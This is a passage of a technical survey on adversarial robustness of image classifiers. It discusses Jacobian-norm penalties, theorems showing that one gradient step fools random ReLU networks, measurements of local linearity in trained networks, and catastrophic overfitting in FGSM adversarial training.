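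The argument relies on the assumption that a defence has to protect against perturbations along v₁. This is correct if the attacker wants to change the logits as much as possible, but perturbing along the loss gradient can be more effective at changing the label.

Their explanation also predicts the wrong dependence on perturbation size. Within a linear region, the angle between the gradient and v₁ doesn't depend on the perturbation's length, so one-step training should be about as inadequate for small attacks as for large ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 74.7% at a limit of 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, but 0% at 8/255. This pattern fits a change in the Jacobian over the length of the attack better than it fits a poor estimate of v₁.

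Modified one-step methods also work at 8/255. The same paper lists 41.7% for N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the gradient step, and 42.4% for its own method. On a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 44.4% for N-FGSM and 43.2% for FGSM with a random start. At 12/255, the random-start version fell to 0%, while N-FGSM kept 30.3%. These results show that several steps are not always necessary, although one-step methods need care to avoid such sudden failures.

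The evidence on input-gradient penalties has shifted too. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported that earlier results were mixed and that such penalties had not yet matched multi-step adversarial training. Its own method estimates the penalty by finite differences, and it was competitive while taking a fraction of the training time. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had also found that gradient penalties and adversarial training gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, though for very small perturbations.

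The strongest evidence comes from ImageNet, where *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a Swin Transformer image classifier with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at unaltered images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, it classified 51.6% of images correctly, compared with 56.1% for the best adversarially trained model and 0% after ordinary training. The penalty recovered 92% of the best model's robust accuracy and used 60% of the compute of adversarial training with three PGD steps. Multi-step training was still better, but by much less than one would expect if a single gradient missed the main direction of attack.

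### Penalties on all the singular values

Roth and colleagues also expected a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm to protect less well than one on its largest singular value. They describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of all singular values, which is a mistake. It is the square root of the sum of their squares:

‖J‖_F = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

The nuclear norm is the plain sum of the singular values. For singular values of 4 and 3, the spectral norm is 4, the Frobenius norm is 5 and the nuclear norm is 7. *SORA* (2026) defines the nuclear norm correctly when describing a defence that penalises this norm of the output changes caused by a one-step attack.

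The correction weakens the group's argument without overturning it. The Frobenius norm is still an upper bound on the spectral norm, as the group says, so making it small guarantees a small σ₁. With ten logits, it is also never more than √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the spectral norm. Unlike a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which has the same gradient for each of them, a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm has the largest gradient for the largest singular value, because the derivative of σᵢ² is 2σᵢ.

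Two years before Roth's paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, had tried the Frobenius penalty. They trained a network normally, then continued training with the penalty on its logit Jacobian. Their justification was the bound

distance to the nearest boundary ≥ m / (√2 ‖J‖_F),

where m is the smallest margin over any rival class and the distance is the one in the linear approximation. It follows from the bound m/(√2 σ₁) derived earlier, since ‖J‖_F is at least σ₁, and it is looser for the same reason.

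They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly moves the image to the nearest boundary in the current linear approximation. The table gives the average length of the perturbation DeepFool needed, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.7% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial | 22.4% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 23.4% | 1.43% |
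| Penalty on differences between logit gradients | 29.0% | 2.08% |
| Frobenius penalty | 34.2% | 3.42% |
| Frobenius penalty and adversarial training | 36.3% | 6.03% |

On CIFAR-10, the Frobenius penalty nearly tripled the distance to the decision boundary as measured by DeepFool, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.8% to 89.2%. These results are less impressive than they look because the adversarial training followed Goodfellow's group, and the tests used DeepFool, FGSM and an attack that changes one pixel at a time, but not PGD. DeepFool's distance is an upper bound on the true distance, so a penalty that made DeepFool less efficient would also increase the measured distance. AutoAttack often finds failures that PGD misses. For example, the one-step method that reached 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack had 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD.

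The fourth row of the table is surprising. The differences between logit gradients are the margin gradients, which determine the label in the linear model. The sum of their squared lengths over all pairs of classes is a constant times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after subtracting its average row from each row. The ordinary Frobenius penalty therefore differs from a penalty on the margin gradients mainly by also suppressing shifts common to all logits, which can't change the label. Suppressing these shifts seems unlikely to add protection, so the better result probably reflects the strength of the penalty or some other effect on training.

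On MNIST, the penalty cut the Jacobian's average Frobenius norm by a factor of 4.4, from 0.14 to 0.0315, but raised DeepFool's distance by a factor of only 1.7. If margins had stayed the same and the linear approximation had been exact, shrinking the Jacobian uniformly would have raised the distance by a factor of 4.4 too. The norm was higher at perturbed images (0.055), which explains part of the gap, and margins may also have shrunk.

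Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalising the Jacobians of the two layers before the logits, but robustness was generally worse. The penultimate layer was therefore not the best place to apply a penalty, even though Roth's group found that perturbations align with its singular vectors.

### Penalties on sensitive directions since 2025

Roth's theorem led Tsyganov and colleagues to test other norms of the logit Jacobian J. Their proposed penalty uses the length of J's longest column, so it limits how much any single pixel value can change the logits. This length is the (1,2)-operator norm of J, but they call it the two-to-infinity norm because they write the Jacobian with rows and columns swapped. They trained WRN-16-10 networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, then attacked them with two steps of PGD.

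The gains in accuracy under attack were small. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 11.7% without a penalty, 13.3% with the Frobenius penalty and 14.5% with the new one. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 20.2%, 20.7% and 23.4%, and the spectral penalty gave 20.0%, no better than training without a penalty. The attack was weak, with only two PGD steps, so a stronger one would probably reduce all these figures.

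This doesn't directly contradict Roth's results, because the penalties were much weaker. On CIFAR-100, the networks with Frobenius and spectral penalties had a clean accuracy of 75.7%, against 75.5% for the unpenalised network. In Roth's experiments, the 7-layer network became more robust but lost about nine points of clean accuracy. A Jacobian penalty that doesn't reduce clean accuracy may be too weak to add much robustness.

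In the same experiments, Tsyganov's group measured the dominance of the top singular vector more directly by computing the stable rank of the Jacobian, ‖J‖_F² divided by σ₁². It equals 1 if only one singular value is non-zero and rises as more singular values become comparable with the largest. For the unpenalised CIFAR-100 network it was 32, so σ₁² made up about a thirty-second of ‖J‖_F². If prediction minus target projected equally onto all the left singular vectors, the loss gradient would be about 80 degrees from v₁. Real projections are unlikely to be equal, but the top singular value of such a network is not large enough by itself to bring every gradient close to v₁.

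Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, looked for sensitive directions without computing input gradients. At a given image, a ReLU layer has the same effect as subtracting one particular component from its input vector. This let them split the network into a fixed linear map, which is the network with every ReLU removed, and a correction that depends on the image. For a network with L layers of weights, the correction acts along at most L − 1 input directions. One forward pass gives the layer values needed to compute these directions. They span the same space as the correction's singular vectors but generally don't coincide with them.

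They then tested whether attacks on an MNIST network depend on this small space. AutoAttack, with perturbations up to 10% of the image's length, succeeded on 28.0% of images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the space cut the success rate to 9.2%, while removing the part that lay in a random space of the same dimension cut it only to 25.4%. The attacks' success therefore depends heavily on the sensitive directions.

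The sensitive directions were poor attacks by themselves. Moving images along each of them in turn, by up to 30% of the image's length, changed the label to a wrong one for only 7.8% of images, compared with 1.9% for random directions. AutoAttack did far better with perturbations a third as long because it could combine directions according to the label. Johnson and Rim likewise note that their directions show where the network is sensitive, not where the nearest decision boundary lies.

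Their defence penalises changes to the predicted label when the logits move along the matching output directions. Training took about as much computation as training with 2.8 PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, the networks matched those trained with 40 PGD steps for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's length, and those trained with three steps up to 2%. Beyond 2%, multi-step training was better. These perturbations are very small for MNIST, where DeepFool needed an average of 20.7% to fool Jakubovitz and Giryes's undefended network. Agreement at 2% therefore covers only the few images close to a boundary.

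## Random networks: proofs that one gradient step is enough

Several groups have proved much of the linear account for networks with random weights, as they are before training. At almost any input to such a network, a single step along the gradient changes the label. The step is about 1/√d as long as the input, where d is the number of input values, which works out to about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

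The theorems concern classifiers with a single output f(x), whose sign is the label and whose size serves as the margin. With one output, the top singular vector v₁ and the best ℓ2 attack both lie along the gradient ∇f(x), so we can't use the theorems to determine which of the two directions an attack follows when there are more classes.

### A step of length one

Suppose first that the classifier is linear, f(x) = w·x, where w is a random direction of length 1. Let the input have length √d, so that a typical entry has size 1. Then w·x is approximately standard normal, so its size is typically about 1. The gradient is w everywhere, so a gradient step of length |w·x| brings the output to zero. This step is typically about 1/√d of the input's length. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) point out in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that much shorter perturbations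 fail against nearly every random w, so an attacker can't do much better than 1/√d.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aℓ ψ(wℓ·x).

Here ψ is the activation function, such as the ReLU. Each wℓ is a random vector of length about 1, and each aℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

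With ReLUs, the output has a typical size of √½ ≈ 0.7. Each wℓ·x is a standard normal variable and the signs aℓ are random, so the average of f(x)² equals the average of max(0, wℓ·x)², which is ½.

The gradient is (1/√k) times the sum of aℓwℓ over the active units. About half of the units are active, so its squared length is also about ½.

The gradient changes little over a step of length 1. It changes only when a hidden unit switches on or off, which happens when wℓ·x changes sign. A step of length 1 perpendicular to x turns the input by about 1/√d radians, which switches a random unit with probability 1/(π√d). For d = 3,072, about 0.6% of units switch. Adding or removing those units changes the gradient by a vector of length √0.006 ≈ 0.08, about 11% of the gradient's length.

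The output starts about 0.7 from zero and moves towards it at an almost constant rate of 0.7 per unit of distance the input moves. In the linear approximation, the distance the input must move for the output to reach zero is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so a step of length 1 changes the label in 68% of cases and a step of length 2 in 95%. For comparison, the usual ℓ2 benchmark limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 1/55 of the length of an image whose pixel values all equal 0.5, which is 27.7.

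In their proof sketch, Daniely and Mehalel show how much the gradient can change while the argument still holds. Suppose the output is at most a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Then its length stays at least 2C/3, so a gradient step of length 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign.

### The lemma that controls the gradient

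The estimate that 0.6% of units switch assumes a direction chosen without knowledge of the weights, but an attacker's direction is the gradient, which depends on all of them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient simultaneously for every perturbation up to some length R. This suffices because, by their Lemma 1, the error of the linear prediction, as a fraction of the predicted change, is at most the largest relative change of the gradient within the step's length.

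Lemma 7 supplies the bound for smooth activations, where the gradient changes by at most about R√(log k / d), apart from constants and a term that vanishes as k grows. Lemma 11 does the same for ReLUs, with the bound

20 (R log²(Rk) √(log d / d))^(1/4) + 40 √(d/k) log(Rk).

Both proofs first establish a bound for a single fixed perturbation, then extend it to a fine grid of perturbations, and finally to the points between them. The last step is easy for a smooth activation, whose gradient changes gradually. A ReLU network's gradient jumps, so the ReLU proof shows that a tiny move off the grid switches at most 4d units on or off. This has little effect only if the layer has many more than d units, so the theorem requires the number of units, k, to exceed a multiple of d log² d.

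The ReLU bound tends to zero as d grows, provided k grows faster than d log² d but not exponentially, but it guarantees nothing at realistic sizes. With d = 3,072, a million hidden units and R = 1, the bound is about 66, while the gradient has length about 0.7.

Experiments suggest that the effect appears in networks much smaller than the proof requires. Bubeck and colleagues tested 100 random networks of each size on 100 inputs each, looking for the smallest multiple of the gradient that changed the output's sign. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, they always found one below their cap of 20. That cap is high, since a multiple of 20 in a ReLU network is a step of length 14, twice the length of the input at d = 50. The average smallest multiple is better evidence, and it stayed roughly constant as d and k increased. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly but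 had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

### Width, depth and activation

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their attack is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that the gradient's length stays above a constant throughout a ball around the input. This holds because a random matrix with far more columns than rows still stretches its input in every output direction after the ReLUs switch off a good share of its columns. The proof requires only that the gradient stay large compared with the output, so the gradient can change direction along the way and the network need not be nearly linear.

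For deeper networks, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, do prove near-linearity. They write the change in the gradient between two inputs as a sum with one term per hidden layer, each covering the units that switch in that layer, and bound the sum in Lemma 2.8. The narrowest earlier layer matters most, because it limits how many different perturbations can reach the later ones. The required widths are again far larger than those used in practice. Even with all unspecified constants set to 1, a network with one hidden layer and a widest layer of 3,072 would need more than 10²⁰⁰ units in its narrowest layer.

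Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, remove the upper limit on width. They prove only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output. But in a two-layer network, the slope of each hidden unit at x depends on the first-layer weights W only through Wx. The part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is independent of Wx, so they can treat it as freshly drawn. This method also covers infinitely wide networks, and activations that are neither ReLUs nor smooth.

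Most image classifiers are convolutional, but the theory for convolutional networks is more recent. Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks of any width, but at a distance greater than 1/√d and without a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel proved that a single gradient step at the 1/√d scale finds one with probability at least 0.95. To limit how much the gradient changes, they bound the singular values of each convolution one spatial frequency at a time, much as Szegedy's group computed layer norms in 2013.

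| Theorem | Depth | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed | each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | below exponential in d; for ReLU, also above d log² d | smooth or ReLU | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed | narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | one step |
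| Montanari and Wu | fixed | large, with no upper limit | almost any continuous function | one step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | fixed, convolutional | channels may not increase much between layers | smooth, excluding ReLU | one step |

The restriction to a fixed depth is partly unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a wide enough random ReLU network with at least d³ layers gives nearly the same output for all inputs of equal length. Each layer brings different inputs closer in direction. Two perpendicular inputs are on average about 71 degrees apart after one wide layer and 60 degrees after two. After enough layers they are almost parallel and the output has the same sign everywhere, which makes the network useless as a classifier. It has no adversarial examples because its output is large compared with its gradient along the sphere of inputs.

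### Why the output is so close to zero

Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation. That is fair for random networks, but the proof requires both near-linearity and an output that starts close to zero, which follows from the randomness of the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so the distance to the boundary in the linear approximation is the input's length times the cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. A random gradient is almost perpendicular to any given input, at about 89 degrees for d = 3,072. Even a perfectly linear classifier would have inputs this close to its boundary if its weights were unrelated to the data, but training is supposed to change the angle.

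Another argument for fragility doesn't use linearity. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and each label covers a fixed share of it, most inputs lie close to the decision boundary, however curved it is. Montanari and Wu note that this explains why adversarial examples are common but not why one gradient step finds them, which near-linearity helps explain. Daniely and Schacham object that the argument applies to every classifier on such data, including robust ones. It can't explain failures on tasks that people perform without being fooled.

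### Perturbations that share a direction

Removing the ReLUs from a random two-layer network leaves a linear function whose gradient is proportional to Σ aℓwℓ, summed over all units. At any input, the ReLU network's gradient contains about half of these terms, so the angle between the two gradients is about 45 degrees. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along the linear function's fixed gradient would therefore also work in their ReLU theorem, as long as its sign matches the current label.

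The same direction explains a result in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022). They computed a one-step perturbation for each training input and gave it that input's label. For a random two-layer ReLU network, they proved that a hyperplane separates the two classes of perturbations with high probability. The loss gradient points opposite to ∇f(x) for inputs labelled +1 and along ∇f(x) for inputs labelled −1. Since every ∇f(x) has a positive dot product with Σ aℓwℓ, the two classes of perturbations fall on opposite sides.

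Zhang and colleagues extended the proof to networks whose weights stay near their random starting values during training. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a low learning rate and found that its adversarial perturbations were almost linearly separable. A linear classifier fitted to perturbations of training images also worked on perturbations of test images. With larger learning rates, other attacks or adversarial training, the perturbations were less cleanly separable but still much easier to classify linearly than the images. Some of this separability is expected because the attack uses the correct label to compute each perturbation. The result is evidence that gradients at different images share directions, but it doesn't measure how linear the network is along any one of them.

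### After training

These theorems apply to most networks drawn at random, but trained networks are very unusual among those. Adversarial training can make a network resist one-step attacks without changing its architecture, so no theorem about architecture alone can prove that one gradient step fools every trained network. Real classifiers also have several outputs, and many have max-pooling, normalisation or skip connections, which the networks in these theorems lack.

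Training also moves the output away from zero. If the output grew from 0.7 to 7 while the gradient's length stayed at 0.7, the attacker would need a step of length 10 in the linear approximation, or 18% of a CIFAR-10 input's length. Ordinary trained networks fail at much smaller perturbations, so either their gradients have grown almost as fast as their outputs, or curvature reduces the step the attacker needs. The theorems on random weights don't predict either effect.

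Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on MNIST. They trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, scaled every image to length 28, and attacked 1,000 of them by gradient descent. For most images they found an adversarial example within a few units of distance. The theory for random weights predicts a distance of order 1, so the scale is roughly right, but one easy dataset with d = 784 can't show how the distance depends on d.

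Two theorems apply to trained networks. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) study two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow until they classify every training input correctly. Each hidden unit's weight vector is then, up to scale, a weighted sum of training inputs. Let u be the sum of all training inputs labelled +1 minus the sum of those labelled −1. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, every unit that raises the output has a positive dot product with u, and every unit that lowers it has a negative one. Moving an input in the direction −u therefore decreases the pre-activation of every unit that raises the output and increases that of every unit that lowers it.

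Training finds a less robust classifier than the data allow. Nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input would tolerate perturbations of up to 71% of an input's length. But according to Montanari and Wu, the theorem holds for at most √d training inputs. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that limit is 55, and the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000. Raw photographs are also far from perpendicular, because all their pixel values are positive or zero.

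*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies trained networks that keep part of their random initial weights. The training data lie in a linear subspace with fewer dimensions than the input space, and only the first layer is trained. Each gradient update adds multiples of training inputs to a unit's weights, so it changes only the part of the weights inside the subspace. The part perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value and doesn't affect the network's output on the training data.

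An attacker who steps out of the subspace is therefore attacking a random network. If half of the units are active and the subspace is small, the gradient outside it still has a length of about 0.7, and the 1/√d scaling still holds as long as the output hasn't grown much. Weight decay weakens the effect because it also shrinks the random part of the weights. Natural images don't lie in a flat subspace, but they vary very little in many directions. Since each update is proportional to the training input, training changes the random weights only slowly along those directions.

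## How linear trained networks are over the size of an attack

The theorems prove that a network with random weights is nearly linear over a step much shorter than its input. Researchers have to measure how linear a trained network is, and the result depends heavily on the training method. Training against a one-step attack can produce a network whose gradient at an image gives almost no information about the adversarial examples near that image.

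### Finding every linear region along a line

A straight line between two images passes through a finite number of a ReLU network's linear regions. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) find all of them, one layer at a time. Suppose a hidden unit in the first layer receives the value a at the start of the line and b at the end. In between, this value changes at a constant rate, so the unit switches on or off at the fraction

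−a / (b − a)

of the way along, if that fraction lies between 0 and 1. Computing the fraction for every unit and sorting the results divides the line into pieces. On each piece the first layer's output also moves along a straight line, so the same calculation works for the second layer, piece by piece, and then for the third.

In the small network with hidden values x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the first hidden value stays at 3 along the line from (2, 1) to (1, 2), while the second falls from 1 to −1. The second unit switches off halfway, at (1.5, 1.5), so the network has two linear pieces along this line.

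Max-pooling adds a border wherever a different value becomes the largest in its window. With l ReLU layers of d units each, there are at most on the order of dˡ pieces. Few units switch along any one line, so the method usually takes seconds, even for networks with over 60,000 units, but it takes more than an hour on ImageNet networks with very large max-pooling layers.

### More regions in the direction of the attack

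Sotoudeh and Thakur used the method to count regions per unit of distance along lines from test images, in the FGSM direction and in a random direction. For one photograph of a bird, an ordinary network had about 213 regions per unit of distance in the FGSM direction, where the label changed to cat, and 129 in a random direction, where it didn't. The table gives the median ratio between the two directions. DiffAI is a training method for provably robust networks.

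| Training | MNIST: FGSM regions per random region | CIFAR-10: FGSM regions per random region |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |

They interpreted Goodfellow's group as assuming that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region, and concluded that this basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. The counts do refute that assumption, as does the finding by Roth's group that about 3% of hidden units switch under an attack of realistic size.

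But the number of regions is a poor measure of how good the linear approximation is. A function of one variable could have a hundred equal pieces between 0 and 1, with slopes that alternate between 1.01 and 0.99. Extrapolating from the slope at 0 gives a rise of 1.01, and the true rise is 1.00, an error of 1%. Another function, with slope 1 up to the midpoint and −1 after it, has only two pieces, but the same extrapolation gives a rise of 1 when the true rise is zero.

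Small kinks can also add up. If each of a hundred kinks raises the slope by 0.01, the slope doubles from 1 to 2 and the function rises by 1.5 instead of 1. The error therefore depends on how much the slope changes at each kink and on whether the changes cancel.

The same holds for random networks in many dimensions. In the two-layer networks that Bubeck's group studied, a random step of length 1 changes the gradient by about 11% for inputs of CIFAR-10's size, however many hidden units there are. The step crosses about 60 borders in a network with 10,000 units and about 6,000 in one with a million, but both networks are equally close to linear.

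Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the argument doesn't need exact linearity, so they also measured how much the gradient changes. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each region on the way to the adversarial image, weighting each region by its length. The average error was above 250%, which is much better evidence against near-linearity than the region counts.

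A change of direction alone can't produce an error that large, because a gradient that kept its length and reversed completely would differ from the original by only 200% of that length. The gradients must therefore have grown, at least on average, which agrees with the finding by Roth's group that in an ordinary network the largest singular value rises sharply as an image moves away from its original position. A few images with tiny initial gradients can also dominate such an average. If the gradient grows without turning much, the original gradient still gives a good attack direction, and the attack does more damage than the linear approximation predicts. So the measurement is stronger evidence against linearity as a cause of fragility than against using the gradient to choose an attack direction.

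On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks had about 1.5 times as many regions along a line as PGD-trained networks and 3.4 times as many as DiffAI networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur took this as a sign that robust training makes networks more linear. Their MNIST results support the claim only for DiffAI, since the PGD-trained network had more regions than the ordinary one (about 25% more along random lines). They leave open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust or is a side effect of robust training.

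### Near-linearity as a guide to the target class

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, reached a more favourable view of linearity, and used it to build an attack. They distinguish three scales. Over tiny distances a ReLU network is exactly linear, and over long distances it is far from linear. The intermediate scale is the typical distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. They call a network N almost linear at that scale if the relative change in its gradient,

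‖∇N(x + v) − ∇N(x)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

tends to zero as the number of inputs d grows, for steps v that are short compared with √d. Bubeck's group proved this property for random networks.

The attack uses the linear approximation to choose a target class. An attacker who can run only a few targeted attacks per image has to guess which wrong classes are closest. AutoAttack tries the nine classes with the highest logits after the predicted one. In a linear model, however, the closest wrong class is the one with the smallest m/‖Jᵀd‖, the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient.

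Suppose cat, dog and truck have logits of 5.0, 3.5 and 2.0, and the network predicts cat. The margins over dog and truck are 1.5 and 3.0. If the margin gradients have lengths 1 and 4, the boundary with dog is 1.5 away and the boundary with truck is 0.75 away, so truck is the better target despite its lower logit.

MALT takes the 100 classes with the highest logits, ranks them by this ratio, and targets the top nine with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. In two ImageNet examples where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits. Melamed and colleagues tested MALT on nine defended networks from a public benchmark.

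| Data and ℓ∞ limit | Networks | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Further drop under MALT | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 4 | 36.9% to 42.7% | 0 to 0.07 points | 3.4 to 3.9 times |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 5 | 56.5% to 59.9% | 0.02 to 0.06 points | 4.9 to 5.2 times |

MALT fooled every network on all the images that AutoAttack did, plus a few more. The largest differences were seven images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and three out of 5,000 on ImageNet.

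Little of MALT's speed-up comes directly from the ranking. The group counts at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image for MALT and 9,727 for AutoAttack. AutoAttack spends 5,000 of its passes on Square, an attack that uses no gradients, 2,727 on another attack called FAB, and the remaining 2,000 on APGD, which is about as many as MALT uses. MALT is faster because it skips Square and FAB, which APGD with better targets makes unnecessary on these networks.

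This success is only moderate evidence of near-linearity. The linear approximation only has to put the classes in roughly the right order, and APGD then recomputes the gradient at every step. The ranking also divides by the ℓ2 norm of the margin gradient, although under the linear model the ℓ1 norm is the correct one for attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, so the ranking evidently works despite some error.

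### Direct measurements on defended networks

Melamed and colleagues also measured the relative change in the gradient directly, on one ImageNet network and one CIFAR-100 network. They divided a step of the maximum allowed size into 100 equal parts and recomputed the gradient after each. In random directions the total change was very small. In the direction of the gradient it was larger, because small changes accumulated over the parts. They then plotted the logits of several images along attack directions, and the curves were close to the straight lines given by the linear approximation. The curves were less straight for an image on which AutoAttack had failed.

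The average change in the gradient was about the same on both datasets, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. The group interprets this as support for near-linearity, but its own definition requires the change to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. The two networks also differ in architecture, training data and attack limits, so comparing them can't establish how the change depends on dimension.

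They also proved a theorem for two-layer networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace, the setting of Melamed's earlier work with Yehudai and Vardi. For a step of length R out of the subspace, the part of the gradient outside it changes by at most

20LR(√(log(m/p)/(d − k)) + log(1/p)/m),

with probability at least 1 − p. Here m is the number of hidden units, k the dimension of the subspace, and L limits how fast the slope of the activation function can change. The activation must be smooth with a slope that never falls below some positive number, which excludes the ReLU. The bound shrinks as d − k grows, but slowly. With 3,000 dimensions outside the subspace, 10,000 hidden units, L = 1 and p = 0.05, it is about 1.3 for a step of length 1. For a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope is at most 1, the guaranteed length of the gradient is below 1, so the theorem promises nothing at that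 size.

Both measured networks were adversarially trained. This largely reconciles these results with those of Sotoudeh and Thakur, since Roth's group had found in 2020 that the linear approximation has a much smaller error in defended networks than in ordinary ones. MALT's results show that near-linearity helps an attacker against defended networks, but they don't support the claim that linearity makes ordinary networks fragile, because the measured networks are among the most robust available.

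### The collapse of one-step adversarial training

Training against FGSM relies on the linear approximation in every update. FGSM finds the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit if the loss gradient is constant over the cube of allowed perturbations. If the gradient changes too much, the network trains on perturbations that are far from the worst.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one-step training can work almost as well as multi-step training. They gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to its failure, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero while the network continues to resist the FGSM attack used in training. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained and tested at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The test attack used 50 PGD steps and ten random starts.

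| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, with training stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

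One-step training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for seven steps.

A random start means adding noise within the limit before computing the gradient, then moving the result back inside the limit after the step. Wong and colleagues proposed that this helps because it gives the network more varied perturbations. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel value by 8/255, up or down, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A step of 16/255 has the same effect from any starting point, because it is long enough to move every value to the edge of its allowed range.

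Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by running ten-step PGD training and moving every final perturbation to a corner of the cube. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for unmodified PGD training. Variety therefore isn't necessary, at least when the attack takes several steps.

They proposed instead that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. For a limit ε and a step size α of up to 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

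√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)).

With ε = 8/255, this is about 7.1/255 for α = 10/255 and the full 8/255 for α = 16/255, which fits the collapse in the table. A shorter step keeps the image closer to the point where the gradient was computed, so the linear approximation is more accurate. To test this, they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255, with no randomness. With training stopped early where necessary, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full step.

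Shorter steps only raise the perturbation size at which the problem appears. In the same study, plain FGSM training worked for perturbation limits up to 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. With early stopping, the random-start method kept some robustness at 16/255, reaching 22.2% compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

### Gradient alignment before and after the collapse

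Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)),

where every entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. The measure is 1 for a function that is linear throughout the cube and near 0 when the two gradients are almost perpendicular. It ignores the length of the gradient, so multiplying the loss by ten would not affect it. It also samples random perturbations, whereas the gradient usually changes more along the direction of an attack.

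They followed a ResNet-18 through 30 epochs (passes through the training images) of FGSM training at 8/255. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times that under FGSM, so FGSM's single step raised the loss nearly as much as PGD's several steps. Then, around epoch 23, all three quantities in the table changed within about one epoch.

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
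|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

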